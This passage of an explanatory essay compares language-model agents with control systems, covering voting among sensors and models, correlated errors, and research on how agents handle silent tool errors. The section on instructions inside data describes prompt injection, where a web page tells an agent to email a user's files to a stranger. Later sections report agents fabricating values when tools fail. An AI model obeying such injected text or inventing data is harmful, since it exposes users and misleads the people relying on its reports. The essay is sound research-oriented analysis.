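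Some functions don't have to use a vote. The A330's stall warning uses the highest valid angle of attack, so a single working sensor can trigger it. This rule causes more false alarms than a vote would, since one sensor that wrongly reads high is enough to set off the warning, but a false stall warning is usually less dangerous than a missing one.

Despite these accidents, voting works well against faults that affect one sensor at a time. Its successes are much harder to count, because when a vote removes a single faulty sensor, the flight continues and nobody writes an accident report. It is harder to give the sensors different weaknesses, for example by using different designs or by comparing them with the aircraft's motion, as the second monitor in Ossmann and Joos's design does.

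### Records that exist only once

An engineer can add another thermometer to a room, because any number of instruments can measure the room's temperature. A sale made in October can't be measured again, and the till recorded it only once. The sales database, the monthly report and the manager's dashboard all derive from that record, so an agent that queries both the database and the dashboard gets two answers from one measurement. In the arithmetic above, nearly all failures would then have a common cause, and a vote would be about as unreliable as a single query.

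Many important facts have one authoritative source. A company has one ledger, a hospital has one record for each patient, and a court has one docket (the official list of filings and hearings) for each case. The organisation may well keep copies on several machines. This protects the data from a broken disk, but the software also copies each wrong entry to every machine, usually within moments.

A designer's options for checking a single record depend on whether the thing it describes still exists. If a patient's record omits an allergy, querying the hospital's database again won't reveal it, but a doctor can ask the patient or order a test. Similarly, warehouse staff can recount their stock. These are real second measurements, though an agent usually needs a person to make them. But nobody can observe past events, such as October's sales, a second time.

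Some records largely settle the facts they report. A court works from its own docket, so for most purposes the date in the docket is the filing date. An agent can still misread the docket or receive an old copy, and checking again may fix those faults. But if a clerk entered the wrong date, the agent needs to see the stamped document instead of querying the docket again.

### Web pages that copy one another

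The web seems to offer plenty of sources. In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) examined websites that publish stock prices and flight times. They had expected these data to be fairly clean, but the sites often contradicted one another, and some were quite inaccurate. An agent that reads one such site therefore has good reason to consult others.

If sources make errors independently, voting should work even better for names than for temperatures. When two sources each name the wrong store out of 40, and every wrong name is equally likely, they will choose the same one only once in 39 times, so a false answer would rarely win a majority. But if sources copy from one another, an error gains a vote with each copy. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues give the examples of a premature obituary of Steve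 Jobs and a false report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, a paper from 2009, show the effect with five sources that list where five database researchers work. Only source 1 is right about everyone. Sources 4 and 5 copy from source 3, with some changes:

| Source | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
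| Source 1 | MIT | MSR | MSR | UCI | Google |
| Source 2 | Berkeley | MSR | MSR | AT&T | Google |
| Source 3 | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| Source 4 | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| Source 5 | MS | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |

A majority vote gets Dewitt, Carey and Halevy wrong. If a program ignores sources 4 and 5, it gets everyone right except Carey, for whom the three remaining sources all disagree. Giving more weight to sources that seem accurate then selects source 1's answer for Carey.

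A program that weighs sources by their apparent accuracy but ignores copying would rate sources 3 and 4 highest, because they often agree with a majority they helped to create. In some of Dong and colleagues' simulations, this kind of weighting did worse than a plain vote.

Their method detects copying from shared mistakes. Two good sources will often agree because both are right, but they should seldom make the same mistake. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that a source is wrong about an item, $n$ the number of possible wrong values and $c$ the share of a copier's values that it copies. Two independent sources give the same wrong value with probability

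$$n \times \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{n}$$

If one copies from the other, the probability is

$$c\,\varepsilon + (1-c)\,\frac{\varepsilon^2}{n}$$

With the settings that Dong and colleagues used for a test on real data ($\varepsilon = 0.2$, $n = 100$ and $c = 0.8$), the three possible observations have very different effects:

| What two sources give for one item | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
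|---|---|---|---|
| The same right value | 0.64 | 0.77 | multiplied by 1.2 |
| The same wrong value | 0.0004 | 0.16 | multiplied by 400 |
| Different values | 0.36 | 0.07 | divided by 5 |

Detecting the copying and deciding which values are wrong depend on each other, so the program starts with a guess and updates each estimate in turn until they settle. In the example above, this took 11 rounds.

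The real data came from 877 online bookshops, which supplied 24,364 listings for 1,263 books. On average, each book had 19 listings and four different author lists. Dong and colleagues checked the results against the covers of 100 randomly chosen books. A plain vote got the authors right for 71 books, and a vote that allowed for copying got 83 right. Also weighting the shops by accuracy raised this to 87, and counting similar lists as partial support raised it to 89. Allowing for copying doesn't explain the whole improvement, since an earlier method that allowed for it only crudely also reached 83.

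The most common error in the plain vote was a missing author, which happened for 23 books. Many shops may shorten long author lists in the same way, so their errors can have a shared cause even if they don't copy one another.

An agent can rarely use this method itself. Dong and colleagues could look for shared mistakes across thousands of listings, while an agent with one question sees one value from each page. A search provider could do the analysis in advance, but a determined publisher can defeat it. In a simulation with 25 honest sources, 1,000 sites that copied everything from one bad source couldn't establish any false values, but six sites could when they copied only half their values and made up the rest.

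### When two answers count as the same

Before a program can count votes, it has to decide which answers agree. With sensors, it can check whether two readings are within a tolerance of each other, such as half a degree. Text answers can agree even when their wording differs. For example, "Mill Lane", "the Mill Lane branch" and "store 12" could be three names for the correct store, while "Mill Road" is a different store. If the program compares exact strings, the three correct answers get one vote each and none has a majority.

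Loose matching causes the opposite error. Dong and colleagues let similar values support each other because a source that gives an affiliation as "UW" may mean "UWisc", the University of Wisconsin. For Halevy, however, "UW" means the University of Washington, so whether two values match depends on whose affiliation is being asked about as well as on the spelling.

General measures of similarity in meaning don't solve this either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models' written answers with experts' answers. One of its measures, BERTScore, uses a language model to rate how similar two texts are in meaning. The models' average BERTScores were all between 0.70 and 0.72, although a separate rating of factual correctness ranged from 0.31 to 0.45. Two legal answers can be nearly identical but cite different articles of law, and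 the citation may be the only part that matters.

The most practical approach is to avoid free text where possible. If each tool or model has to return a store number, a date or one of four options, a program can count the votes exactly. With free text, another language model has to group the answers by meaning, and its mistakes affect the result as much as mistakes in the answers do.

### A second attempt at the same task

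The simplest redundancy for an agent is to do the task again. Tao and Yin show when this works with ToxicBench, their benchmark of corrupted tool outputs over intact tables. They compared four ways of organising the work, with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 118 tasks. Only the first suitable output in each task was wrong:

| Method | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% | 17 seconds |
| Two separate attempts, keeping the second answer | 100% | 36 seconds |
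| A second attempt that checks the first answer | 90% | 34 seconds |
| The same, with a checklist of common errors in both attempts | 97% | 40 seconds |

An ordinary second attempt did best, although nobody told the agent to look for errors. The corruption had ended before the second attempt began, so the agent received correct data. The agents that checked an earlier answer could get correct data too, but they started from a claim that was sometimes false. Their disadvantage may be smaller than it looks, because on 20 of the tasks, human graders rated plain checking as highly as a separate second attempt.

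In the controlled test described earlier, agents recovered only if they got clean data when they checked again. With clean data, fresh attempts succeeded 48 times out of 48 and reviews of the earlier work succeeded 47 times, so the method of checking made almost no difference.

Faults in real tools often persist, so Tao and Yin also ran 1,572 trials in which any suitable output could be corrupted. The chance of corruption ranged from 25 to 100 percent. In 101 of these trials, the agent made a relevant check and still gave the corrupted answer.

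These 101 trials mainly show that a second query is a poor check when it goes through the same faulty tool. In 78 of them, every check also returned corrupted data. The other 23 included at least one clean check, but the scoring program found the right answer in only one of those 23. The trials therefore contain little evidence that agents fail to use a corrected value when they have one, which is a separate problem.

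### Several models as voters

Designers who have only one data source sometimes add redundancy on the other side, by asking several models and taking the majority answer. The benefit again depends on shared errors. Suppose that each of $N$ models makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the correlation between any two models' errors is $\rho$. The average of their errors has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,\bigl(1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr)$$

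Independent models would have a variance of $\sigma^2/N$. The group is therefore worth only as much as a smaller number of independent models:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Five models with $\rho = 0.6$ give $5/3.4$, or about 1.5 effective votes. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, note that the number cannot exceed $1/\rho$, so even a thousand such models would give fewer than 1.7.

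Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation for nine models from seven developers. In two of the three tests, a model decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, it chose the more plausible of two explanations. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer:

| Test | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of the best model |
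|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choice of explanation | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

If the models' errors had been independent, the vote in the first test would have been right about 94 percent of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would predict fewer than one such item. Some of these apparent errors are probably differences of opinion, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

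Manrique and colleagues found a similar result on 305 multiple-choice law questions with clearer answers. Models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model alone. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but the vote provided no way to identify which one.

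Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that both erred chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so a vote among them may well be more accurate overall, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to catch by comparing their answers.

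Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the shared rate is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accept 10 percent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both will accept the same false claim 3.7 percent of the time, nearly four times the rate for independent models. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 lowers this rate to 2.8 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.3 but halving both models' error rates lowers it to 1.7 percent, so choosing more accurate models is often better than choosing models that differ more from each other.

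Gorbett and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. In one comparison, they used simple classifiers that judged whether a claim was true from each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the shared rate fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of classifier, the shared rate rose slightly.

A program can find some errors that two models share without having the right answers. It asks each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share an error. The test misses shared errors when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, as happens when they have learned the same wrong fact.

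Voting among models can help even when their errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judges, each a model paired with a prompt, that checks labels for online shops. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36, which made the panel equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but it still outperformed every individual judge. New prompts for the same family of models added little, because the correlation was 0.53 within families, compared with 0.34 across them.

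Choosing models that differ from one another can also help. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by testing how well pairs of their responses compress together. Majority votes by groups of five models chosen for their differences were wrong about a tenth less often than votes by equally capable groups.

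Asking one model the same question many times is the weakest form of redundancy. Fortuna and Bertalanič show that as the number of attempts grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often, right or wrong. On school mathematics problems, 13 small models were right 34 percent of the time on average. At least one of 30 attempts was right on 54 percent of the problems, but when the models answered without reasoning first, voting closed almost none of that gap. Averaging didn't help much with rough numerical estimates either, because errors shared by all of a model's attempts made up about 87 percent of the squared error.

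Disagreement between models can still serve as a warning. In Kohli's first test, the nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and right on 91 percent of those. On the remaining items, the vote was right about 63 percent of the time. An agent could therefore accept unanimous answers for low-stakes work and send the rest to a person, but 91 percent accuracy is far too low for a large payment.

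### Voting on how to read a source

Voting among models cannot detect an error in a source they all read, even if the models are perfect and independent. When the sales database returns "Harbour Street, £48,210", five models can all read the line correctly and report Harbour Street. Their agreement confirms what the database returned, but provides no evidence about which store sold the most.

Suppose the database is wrong for 2 percent of questions and a model misreads its output 3 percent of the time. A single model then gives a wrong answer about 5 percent of the time. Voting could at best remove the misreadings and reduce this to 2 percent, however many models vote.

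Having several models read the same text and vote is worthwhile when the text is hard to interpret. A long contract may contain a termination clause on page 4 and an exception on page 60, and a second model could find the exception that the first one missed. Kohli's sentence-pair tests resemble this kind of task, so it is reasonable to expect two or three effective votes. A single name and amount in a fixed format leaves almost nothing to misread, so the extra models add cost without much benefit.

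A designer who reports that "five models agreed" should also report how many sources the models used. If all five read the same web page, their agreement is evidence of what the page says. To test the page's claim, at least one model would have to check a source that doesn't depend on the page, such as the original court ruling behind a news report.

### Where redundancy works for agents

An agent can often get redundancy by going back to the raw data behind a summary. In one ToxicBench task, a tool reported the treatment group's result, −0.145, as the control group's. One agent repeated the mistake, while another inspected the rows and matched the number to the right group. For 119 of the benchmark's tasks, Tao and Yin confirmed that a fixed program could recover the right answer from the rows after a single corrupted output. Checking the rows does not protect against faults in the rows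 themselves or in the tool that reads them.

Recomputing a result in code protects against a different set of faults. If a tool returns a total, the agent can fetch the entries and add them up with a short program, which will not make the arithmetic slips that a language model might. Two programs written in different ways are better still. Tao and Yin used this method on their own benchmark, requiring two separate implementations to agree with each reference answer. But both programs will give the same wrong total if they receive the wrong month's entries.

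Independently maintained records come closest to a second sensor. A company and its bank each record the same payment, and a supplier's invoice describes the same delivery as the buyer's receipt. Different people make these records, often with opposite interests. A supplier, for example, gains from an overstated bill at the buyer's expense. The records share few causes of error, which is why accountants compare them.

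The retail chain could use such a record before it pays the October bonus. Suppose nearly all its customers pay by card and the bank lists each store's card takings under the store's address. The agent looks up Harbour Street and finds about £31,000, which doesn't fit the £48,210 from the database. This extra query exposes a fault that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, but it doesn't identify the right store, so the agent still has to look up the others or ask someone to investigate.

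The check works because the bank doesn't use the chain's store numbers. If the finance team has copied the bank's figures into its own system and used the outdated list to match them to stores, the agent will find £48,210 under Harbour Street in that system too. Somebody has to trace where each figure came from to know whether the agent has a second source or another copy of the first.

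## The agent as both controller and interpreter

An agent that has found the bank's record still has to read it, weigh it against the sales database and decide whom to pay. A control system splits this work between an estimator, which turns readings into a state estimate, and a control law, which turns the estimate into a command. In an agent, one language model interprets the readings, judges whether to believe them and chooses the action.

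### The separation principle

A small example shows why engineers can often design the estimator and the control law separately. Suppose that a room is $x$ degrees above its target temperature. The controller doesn't know $x$, but has an estimate $\hat{x}$ whose error averages zero and has variance $P$. An action $u$ changes the temperature by $u$ degrees. The engineer wants the room close to its target without using too much energy, so the controller should minimise

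$$(x+u)^2 + r\,u^2$$

where $r$ is the price of effort. The true value is the estimate plus an error, so the expected cost is

$$(\hat{x}+u)^2 + r\,u^2 + P$$

The action doesn't affect $P$, so the best choice is

$$u = -\frac{\hat{x}}{1+r}$$

however uncertain the estimate is. If the estimate is 2 degrees too warm and $r = 1$, the controller should cool the room by 1 degree. A worse thermometer raises the expected cost but leaves the best action unchanged.

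The separation principle extends this result to plants with many variables and many steps. If the plant is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic, the best controller is a Kalman filter followed by the control law that would be best with perfect sensors. Zhihui Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes this controller as acting as if the estimated state were the true one. One engineer can therefore design the filter from the plant and its noise, while another designs the control law from the plant and the cost.

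*Mean Field approach to stochastic control with partial information* (2019) proves that the principle holds without Gaussian noise if the plant and measurements are linear and the cost is quadratic. However, the filter is harder to compute when the noise is not Gaussian.

The other conditions matter more. If a room 3 degrees too warm would ruin a stock of vaccines, the penalty for error is no longer quadratic, and the controller should cool the room further when its estimate is uncertain. The separation principle can also fail when an action changes what the sensors measure. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (2025) gives such a case, where the standard combination of filter and control law is no longer optimal. An action may then be worth taking partly for the information it brings. An agent is nearly always in this situation, because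 it chooses which tool to call.

A more general form of the principle survives in many of these cases. According to *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025), the two jobs can still be separate if the estimator passes on a probability for every possible state instead of a single best value. Whether this works depends mainly on what information the controller has when it decides. For the October bonus, the estimate would be a probability for each of 40 stores. So the theory doesn't rule out a separate estimator for an agent, but somebody would have to supply the probabilities, and few tools come with an error model for computing them.

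### Where engineers look for a fault

Aircraft dynamics are nonlinear, but engineers still separate estimation from control. A state estimate is a set of numbers with units, so engineers can record and check it. They can run old flight data through the estimator on the ground and compare its output with readings from better instruments. They can test the control law separately in a simulator that supplies the true state. After an incident, a wrong estimate points to the sensors or the filter, while a correct estimate followed by a bad command points to the control law.

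An agent usually has no explicit state estimate, because the model goes straight from the query and the history to an action. The network's internal activations may contain something like one, but no designer specified where it is or what units it has.

The model's written reasoning is the nearest substitute and is worth recording, but it is unreliable. Kraishan cites experiments in which reasoning models often failed to mention the hints that had changed their answers. If an agent pays the bonus to Harbour Street, its log will contain the database's output and the payment, but may not show whether the model ever treated the name as possibly wrong.

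### Outputs that the model misreads or explains away

A current of 12 mA from a temperature sensor means 50 °C because an engineer chose the scale before installing the sensor. If the scale is wrong, the error follows a fixed pattern, and a calibration test will find it. A tool output, by contrast, gets its meaning when the model reads it. Suppose a delivery service returns the status "dispatched", which in that company's system means somebody has printed a label. The output is correct, but an agent may tell the customer that the parcel is on its way. The same model might read the word correctly if its context contained a different history.

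An agent's interpretation can also lead it to discount evidence that a value is wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe a case from RITE in which the model GLM-5.2 had to choose between finance and pets as the topic of a live stream. The task mentioned the user's interest in news about CATL, a battery maker, and in earning extra money with AI. The researchers had changed the category of one article in the user's reading history from "Finance, Stocks" to "Pet, Cat".

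The model treated the article as strong evidence of an interest in pets and requested summaries of the user's short videos. The videos were about comedy, daily life and public speaking, and none were about pets. The model still treated the lack of finance videos as support for an interest in pets. It then recommended keywords such as canned cat food and cat litter.

An estimator such as a Kalman filter can make a similar mistake, discounting good readings because it gives too much weight to its model of the plant. But the residuals then grow, and an engineer who plots them can see that the filter's predictions don't match the readings. The GLM-5.2 run produced no number that grew when the evidence didn't fit.

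### Wrong values that stay in the history

Most estimators gradually forget a single bad reading. A simple filter moves its estimate a fixed fraction $L$ of the way towards each new reading $y$:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{new}} = \hat{x} + L\,(y - \hat{x})$$

If one reading is wrong by $e$ and later ones are right, the error left in the estimate after $k$ more readings is

$$L\,(1-L)^k\,e$$

With $L = 0.3$, a reading that is 10 degrees too high shifts the estimate by 3 degrees. If the next ten readings are good, less than 0.1 degrees of that error remains, so the filter can recover without a fault detector.

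An agent's history has no equivalent of the factor $(1-L)^k$. The wrong value remains in the text unchanged. It also influences which tools the agent calls next, so later outputs may correctly answer the wrong question. If an agent wrongly believes that Harbour Street had the best October, it will look up its staff list. The list will be accurate, and nothing in it will contradict the mistake.

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents carry wrong values forward. The benchmark has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. Agents have to search for suitable tools and make at least five calls per task, often using the output of one call as the input to another. In some runs, the researchers replaced tools along routes to the answer with faulty ones, but always left at least one route working.

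When a tool silently returned a wrong value, agents used it as an input to a later call in 42.2 percent of cases. The rate was 55.9 percent for GPT-5.4 and 75.5 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the silent faults were obvious, such as a refund status of "tuna". When the tool returned an error message instead, no agent passed the message on as a value.

Even when a tool returned an error message, agents sometimes kept searching for tools that could use the output it should have produced, as if they already had it. Still, wrong values returned without an error message reduced accuracy more than either error messages or misleading substitute tools did.

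Useful items in the history had less influence than the wrong values did. Liu and colleagues examined calls that brought failed runs no closer to an answer. When no faults were deliberately introduced, in 78 percent of these calls the agent had already found a tool that would have helped. Agents tended to pick tools from their latest searches and overlook better ones from earlier searches.

Shortening the agent's history can remove a wrong value, but it can also make one that remains harder to question. A summary might keep "top store: Harbour Street" and drop the query that produced it, so the agent has no record of which tool to call again.

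### Instructions inside the data

A faulty thermometer can make a controller act on a false temperature, but a tool output can also give a language-model agent a new goal chosen by an attacker. For example, a web page might contain a sentence telling any agent that reads it to email the user's files to a stranger, and the agent might obey. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, October 2025), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan trace the problem to the design of language models, which receive trusted instructions and untrusted data through the same channel. They argue that physics constrains a radar return, whereas text "can claim anything". They see no easy fix, because an attacker can imitate any marker meant to separate data from instructions. Injected text is also hard to remove, since a summary of the conversation may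 preserve it and deleting the history also deletes the information the agent needs.

### What RITE found

It is difficult to compare how agents handle silent errors if each agent encounters them at a different point or not at all. Zhang and colleagues solved this by replaying part of a recorded task and letting the agent continue from there. They used nine e-commerce workflows from an industrial platform, with inputs based on production logs. The tasks included recommending products, writing scripts for live streams and summarising finished sessions.

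Each of the 167 matched cases has three versions. The recorded history contains the correct value in the first, a plausible wrong value in the second, and a visible failure, such as an error message or an empty field, in the third. Everything else is the same. Ten models continued from each version for up to 25 steps, and another language model judged whether the final answer solved the task. The ranges below cover the ten models:

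| What the history contained | Solved the task | Noticed a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 72–83% | |
| Visible failure | 51–56% | 47–59% |
| Silent error | 28–40% | 21–34% |

An agent counted as noticing a problem only if it mentioned the problem and acted on it, which helps explain why agents scored so low even on visible failures. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 coped best with silent errors but kept only about half of their normal success rate. The eight models with published weights kept 39 percent on average.

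Agents noticed wrong categories least often:

| Silent error | Cases | Noticed | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category too broad or too narrow | 17 | 10% | 14% |
| Neighbouring category | 20 | 12% | 20% |
| Number in a neighbouring range | 32 | 34% | 22% |
| Similar wording with a different meaning | 40 | 23% | 31% |
| Wrong attribute of the right person or item | 35 | 27% | 48% |
| Similar but wrong person or item | 23 | 26% | 51% |

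Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent can check a wrong number against the source, whereas a wrong category looks odd only to a reader who considers the context. For example, "Pet, Cat" would be a valid category for somebody else. The row for numbers also shows that noticing an error isn't enough, since agents noticed wrong numbers most often but solved only 22 percent of those cases.

Agents noticed errors early in the workflow more often than later ones, but they solved only 31 percent of the cases with early errors, compared with 38 percent when the error was in the middle and 40 percent when it was near the end. This fits the argument about persistence, because an early error can affect more steps. The 40 percent figure is rough because only 13 cases had an error near the end.

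A language model judged that 146 of the 167 errors would change the outcome of the business task, such as which product the agent recommends. One harmless error was an average viewing time of 64 seconds instead of 77, which didn't affect the outcome because both exceed the workflow's threshold of 60.

The absolute success rates are probably too low. When people judged 100 of the runs, they accepted 89 answers, while the automatic judge accepted 69. The judge applied the same standard to all three versions, so the comparison between them is more reliable.

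### Calling the tool again

In RITE, agents that refetched the value always got clean data. Among runs in which the agent noticed the error, 65.5 percent succeeded with a refetch and 38.7 percent without one. The difference may partly reflect which agents chose to refetch and in which cases, but it is large enough to suggest that refetching helps.

Agents refetched in only 147 of about 1,575 runs with a silent error. The tool returned the original correct value in 87 of those runs. In the other 60, it returned something that matched neither the correct value nor the wrong one, which can happen when an agent calls a tool with different inputs.

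Good data didn't guarantee a good answer either. Zhang and colleagues read through failed runs in which the second call had returned something usable, and found three ways in which agents lost it:

- An agent replaced the recovered evidence with a rule of its own.
- An agent altered the evidence while choosing from it. One had to select a single topic and merged two instead.
- An agent used the corrected evidence but added claims that no tool had returned, for example about how long somebody had watched.

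One run shows the first of these in detail. The task was to find the last viewer comment in the opening part of a live stream, and the researchers had shifted the start and end times by 140 seconds. The agent's next call failed because an identifier was missing, and this separate, visible error led it to go back and rebuild the request, which returned the right times. It then fetched 482 comments, including the correct last one. But the recording had no labels for the parts of the stream, so the agent invented a ten-minute opening and picked a much earlier comment.

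The agent could reconsider the corrected end time of the recording at every later step, and it eventually replaced that time with a guess. In a control system, no component downstream of the estimator would revise the estimate.

RITE leaves out stale values, such as last month's price, which are a common kind of silent error. Zhang and colleagues defined a category for them but included no cases, because a stale value looks exactly like a current one unless the agent has earlier readings or timestamps to compare it with. The agents had neither, so they could have caught stale values only by luck. Refetching might not fix real stale values anyway. RITE's results therefore describe errors that an agent could in principle detect and repair, and agents may well do worse with stale data.

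### Whether reminders help

If agents accept wrong values too easily, the cheapest remedy is to tell them not to. Studies of this remedy seem to disagree. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, added an instruction to report missing data honestly, and counted how often agents with faulty tools gave a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. Others measured noticing or success:

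| Study | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Check briefly whether each result is as expected | Practically no change in noticing |
| Zhang and colleagues | Before using a result, take a separate step to judge it | More noticing and refetching, but only modest gains in success |
| Zhu and colleagues | Tools may fail; check that data is coherent; stop and report if no route works | A large gain on brief silent faults for Gemini 3.1 Pro, none for MiniMax-M2.7 |
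| Kaynar and colleagues | Report unavailable data and never invent values | Fabricated answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | Keep exploring, sent whenever the agent tried to stop with a wrong answer | Gains of less than 5 points for most models |

Much of the disagreement comes from the faults tested. Zhu and colleagues designed their silent faults to be detectable by common sense, and their warning told agents to check that fields are present and values are reasonable. An agent could therefore find these faults by following the warning.

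In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, the benefit of the honesty instruction depended on the fault in the same way. The instruction reduced fabrication from 15 to 6 percent when the system denied permission to read a file, but fabrication went from 38 to 40 percent when a tool returned only part of the data. An agent that doesn't know half the rows are missing can follow the instruction and still report the wrong total.

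The form of the instruction seems to matter too. Kraishan added one line to the prompt, whereas Zhang and colleagues' State Checker made the check a separate step before the agent could use the result. With this step, GLM-5.2 refetched more than three times as often. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed more errors but solved no more tasks, which fits the earlier finding that agents can lose good evidence after recovering it.

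The studies also differ in what they count as success. Zhu and colleagues count an honest stop as a success when a lasting fault leaves no other route, and their warning tells the agent to stop honestly in that case. Part of the gain on lasting faults may therefore come from telling the agent what counts as success. The gain still has some value, since a company can give its own agents the same explanation.

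A reminder can make a model use evidence it already has, but can't supply missing evidence. A designer can expect it to help with a temperature of −50 °C in Tokyo in July, but hardly at all with the Harbour Street example. It may also reduce accuracy. In the earlier search experiment by Yang and colleagues, models that compared results with their own knowledge became slightly less accurate when the results were right. Zhang and colleagues report the State Checker's effect only for cases with a silent error, so its effect on correct values is unknown.

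### Whether reasoning helps

The evidence on reasoning looks even more contradictory. In Kraishan's study, reasoning models detected faults less often than the models they were paired with. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated more when they had to act without first writing down their reasoning. The rate rose for all four models, from 17.3 to 25.6 percent overall and from 38 to 52 percent when a tool returned partial data.

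Kaynar and colleagues compared each model with and without written reasoning, while Kraishan compared each reasoning model with its partner, which reasoned less. A few sentences of reasoning may be enough for a model to remark that a result looks incomplete, and further reasoning may go mostly into planning the next step. This is consistent with Kraishan's finding that the reasoning models changed their next action more often.

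Differences in measurement may also contribute. Kraishan's judge relied on what the agent wrote, while Kaynar and colleagues compared the final answer with the truth. Kraishan's result varies by model family. The reasoning model noticed 16.6 points less often than its counterpart for Qwen, 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek, and only the Qwen difference held in every analysis.

In both studies, reasoning didn't help agents complete the task. Recovery was about the same for both members of Kraishan's pairs. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, agents reached the correct answer in 45.6 percent of runs with reasoning and 45.5 percent without. Since fabrication rose by 8.3 points without reasoning, honest reports of failure must have fallen by about as much, from 37.1 to 28.9 percent. Reasoning seems to have turned some false answers into admissions that the data was unavailable, which is a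 considerable benefit for a company that would otherwise pay the wrong staff.

Letting an agent write a short thought before each action is therefore sensible. Much less evidence supports choosing a model that reasons longer in the hope that it will be more suspicious. Both studies used models weaker than the best of late 2026, and three pairs are too few to settle the question for reasoning models in general.

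### Pilots and control-room operators

Pilots and the human operators of complex plants read instruments, decide what the readings mean and act on them. An agent may be more like them than like a thermostat. On this view, its weaknesses are the familiar ones of any intelligent operator, and the study of human error is the place to look for remedies.

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979 supports this view. A relief valve opened and then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed. The presidential commission that investigated the accident explained that the light showed only whether the valve was receiving the power that opened it. The power had gone off as intended, but the valve hadn't moved. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, and part of the reactor's core melted.

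The light was working correctly, but the operators misread it. The unusually hot pipe below the valve was evidence against their reading, but they attributed the heat to a leak the valve had before the accident. GLM-5.2 treated the missing finance videos in much the same way. One operator testified that the suggestion to close a backup valve came from a supervisor arriving for the next shift, who had not spent the past two hours believing the wrong explanation.

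Many agent tools report that a command was accepted rather than what it did. For example, a payment service may return "success" after it has accepted a request but before the money has arrived. Designers can fix this by reporting the result, as the nuclear industry did when it made indicators show the state of a valve instead of the command sent to it.

Kraishan compares the agents' behaviour with automation bias, people's tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it, but adds that the mechanism need not be the same. In a study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that those who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Pilots also tended to remember expected warning signs that had never appeared, so their explanations, like a language model's, were an imperfect record of the basis for their decisions.

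Comparing an agent to a human operator explains misreadings better than comparing it to a thermostat, but is less useful for predicting how often they will happen. An operator trains for years on one plant and learns which gauges stick. An agent may encounter a tool for the first time mid-task, and it won't remember next week that the tool was wrong unless somebody stores that fact. Operators also differ from one another, whereas many copies of an agent may all misread the same output in the same way.

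Operators are also protected by automatic systems that don't depend on their interpretation, which many agents lack. Even a sound automatic defence can fail if the interpreter is allowed to override it. At Three Mile Island, emergency pumps started automatically when the pressure fell, but the operators misread the rising water level in one part of the system, concluded that there was too much water, and cut the pumps back.

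### What interpretation adds

A fixed controller handles only the faults its designers expected. If nobody wrote a rule that compares an article's category with the user's other interests, it will accept "Pet, Cat" every time. A language model can detect the mismatch without such a rule because it has learned roughly what cats, shares and battery makers are.

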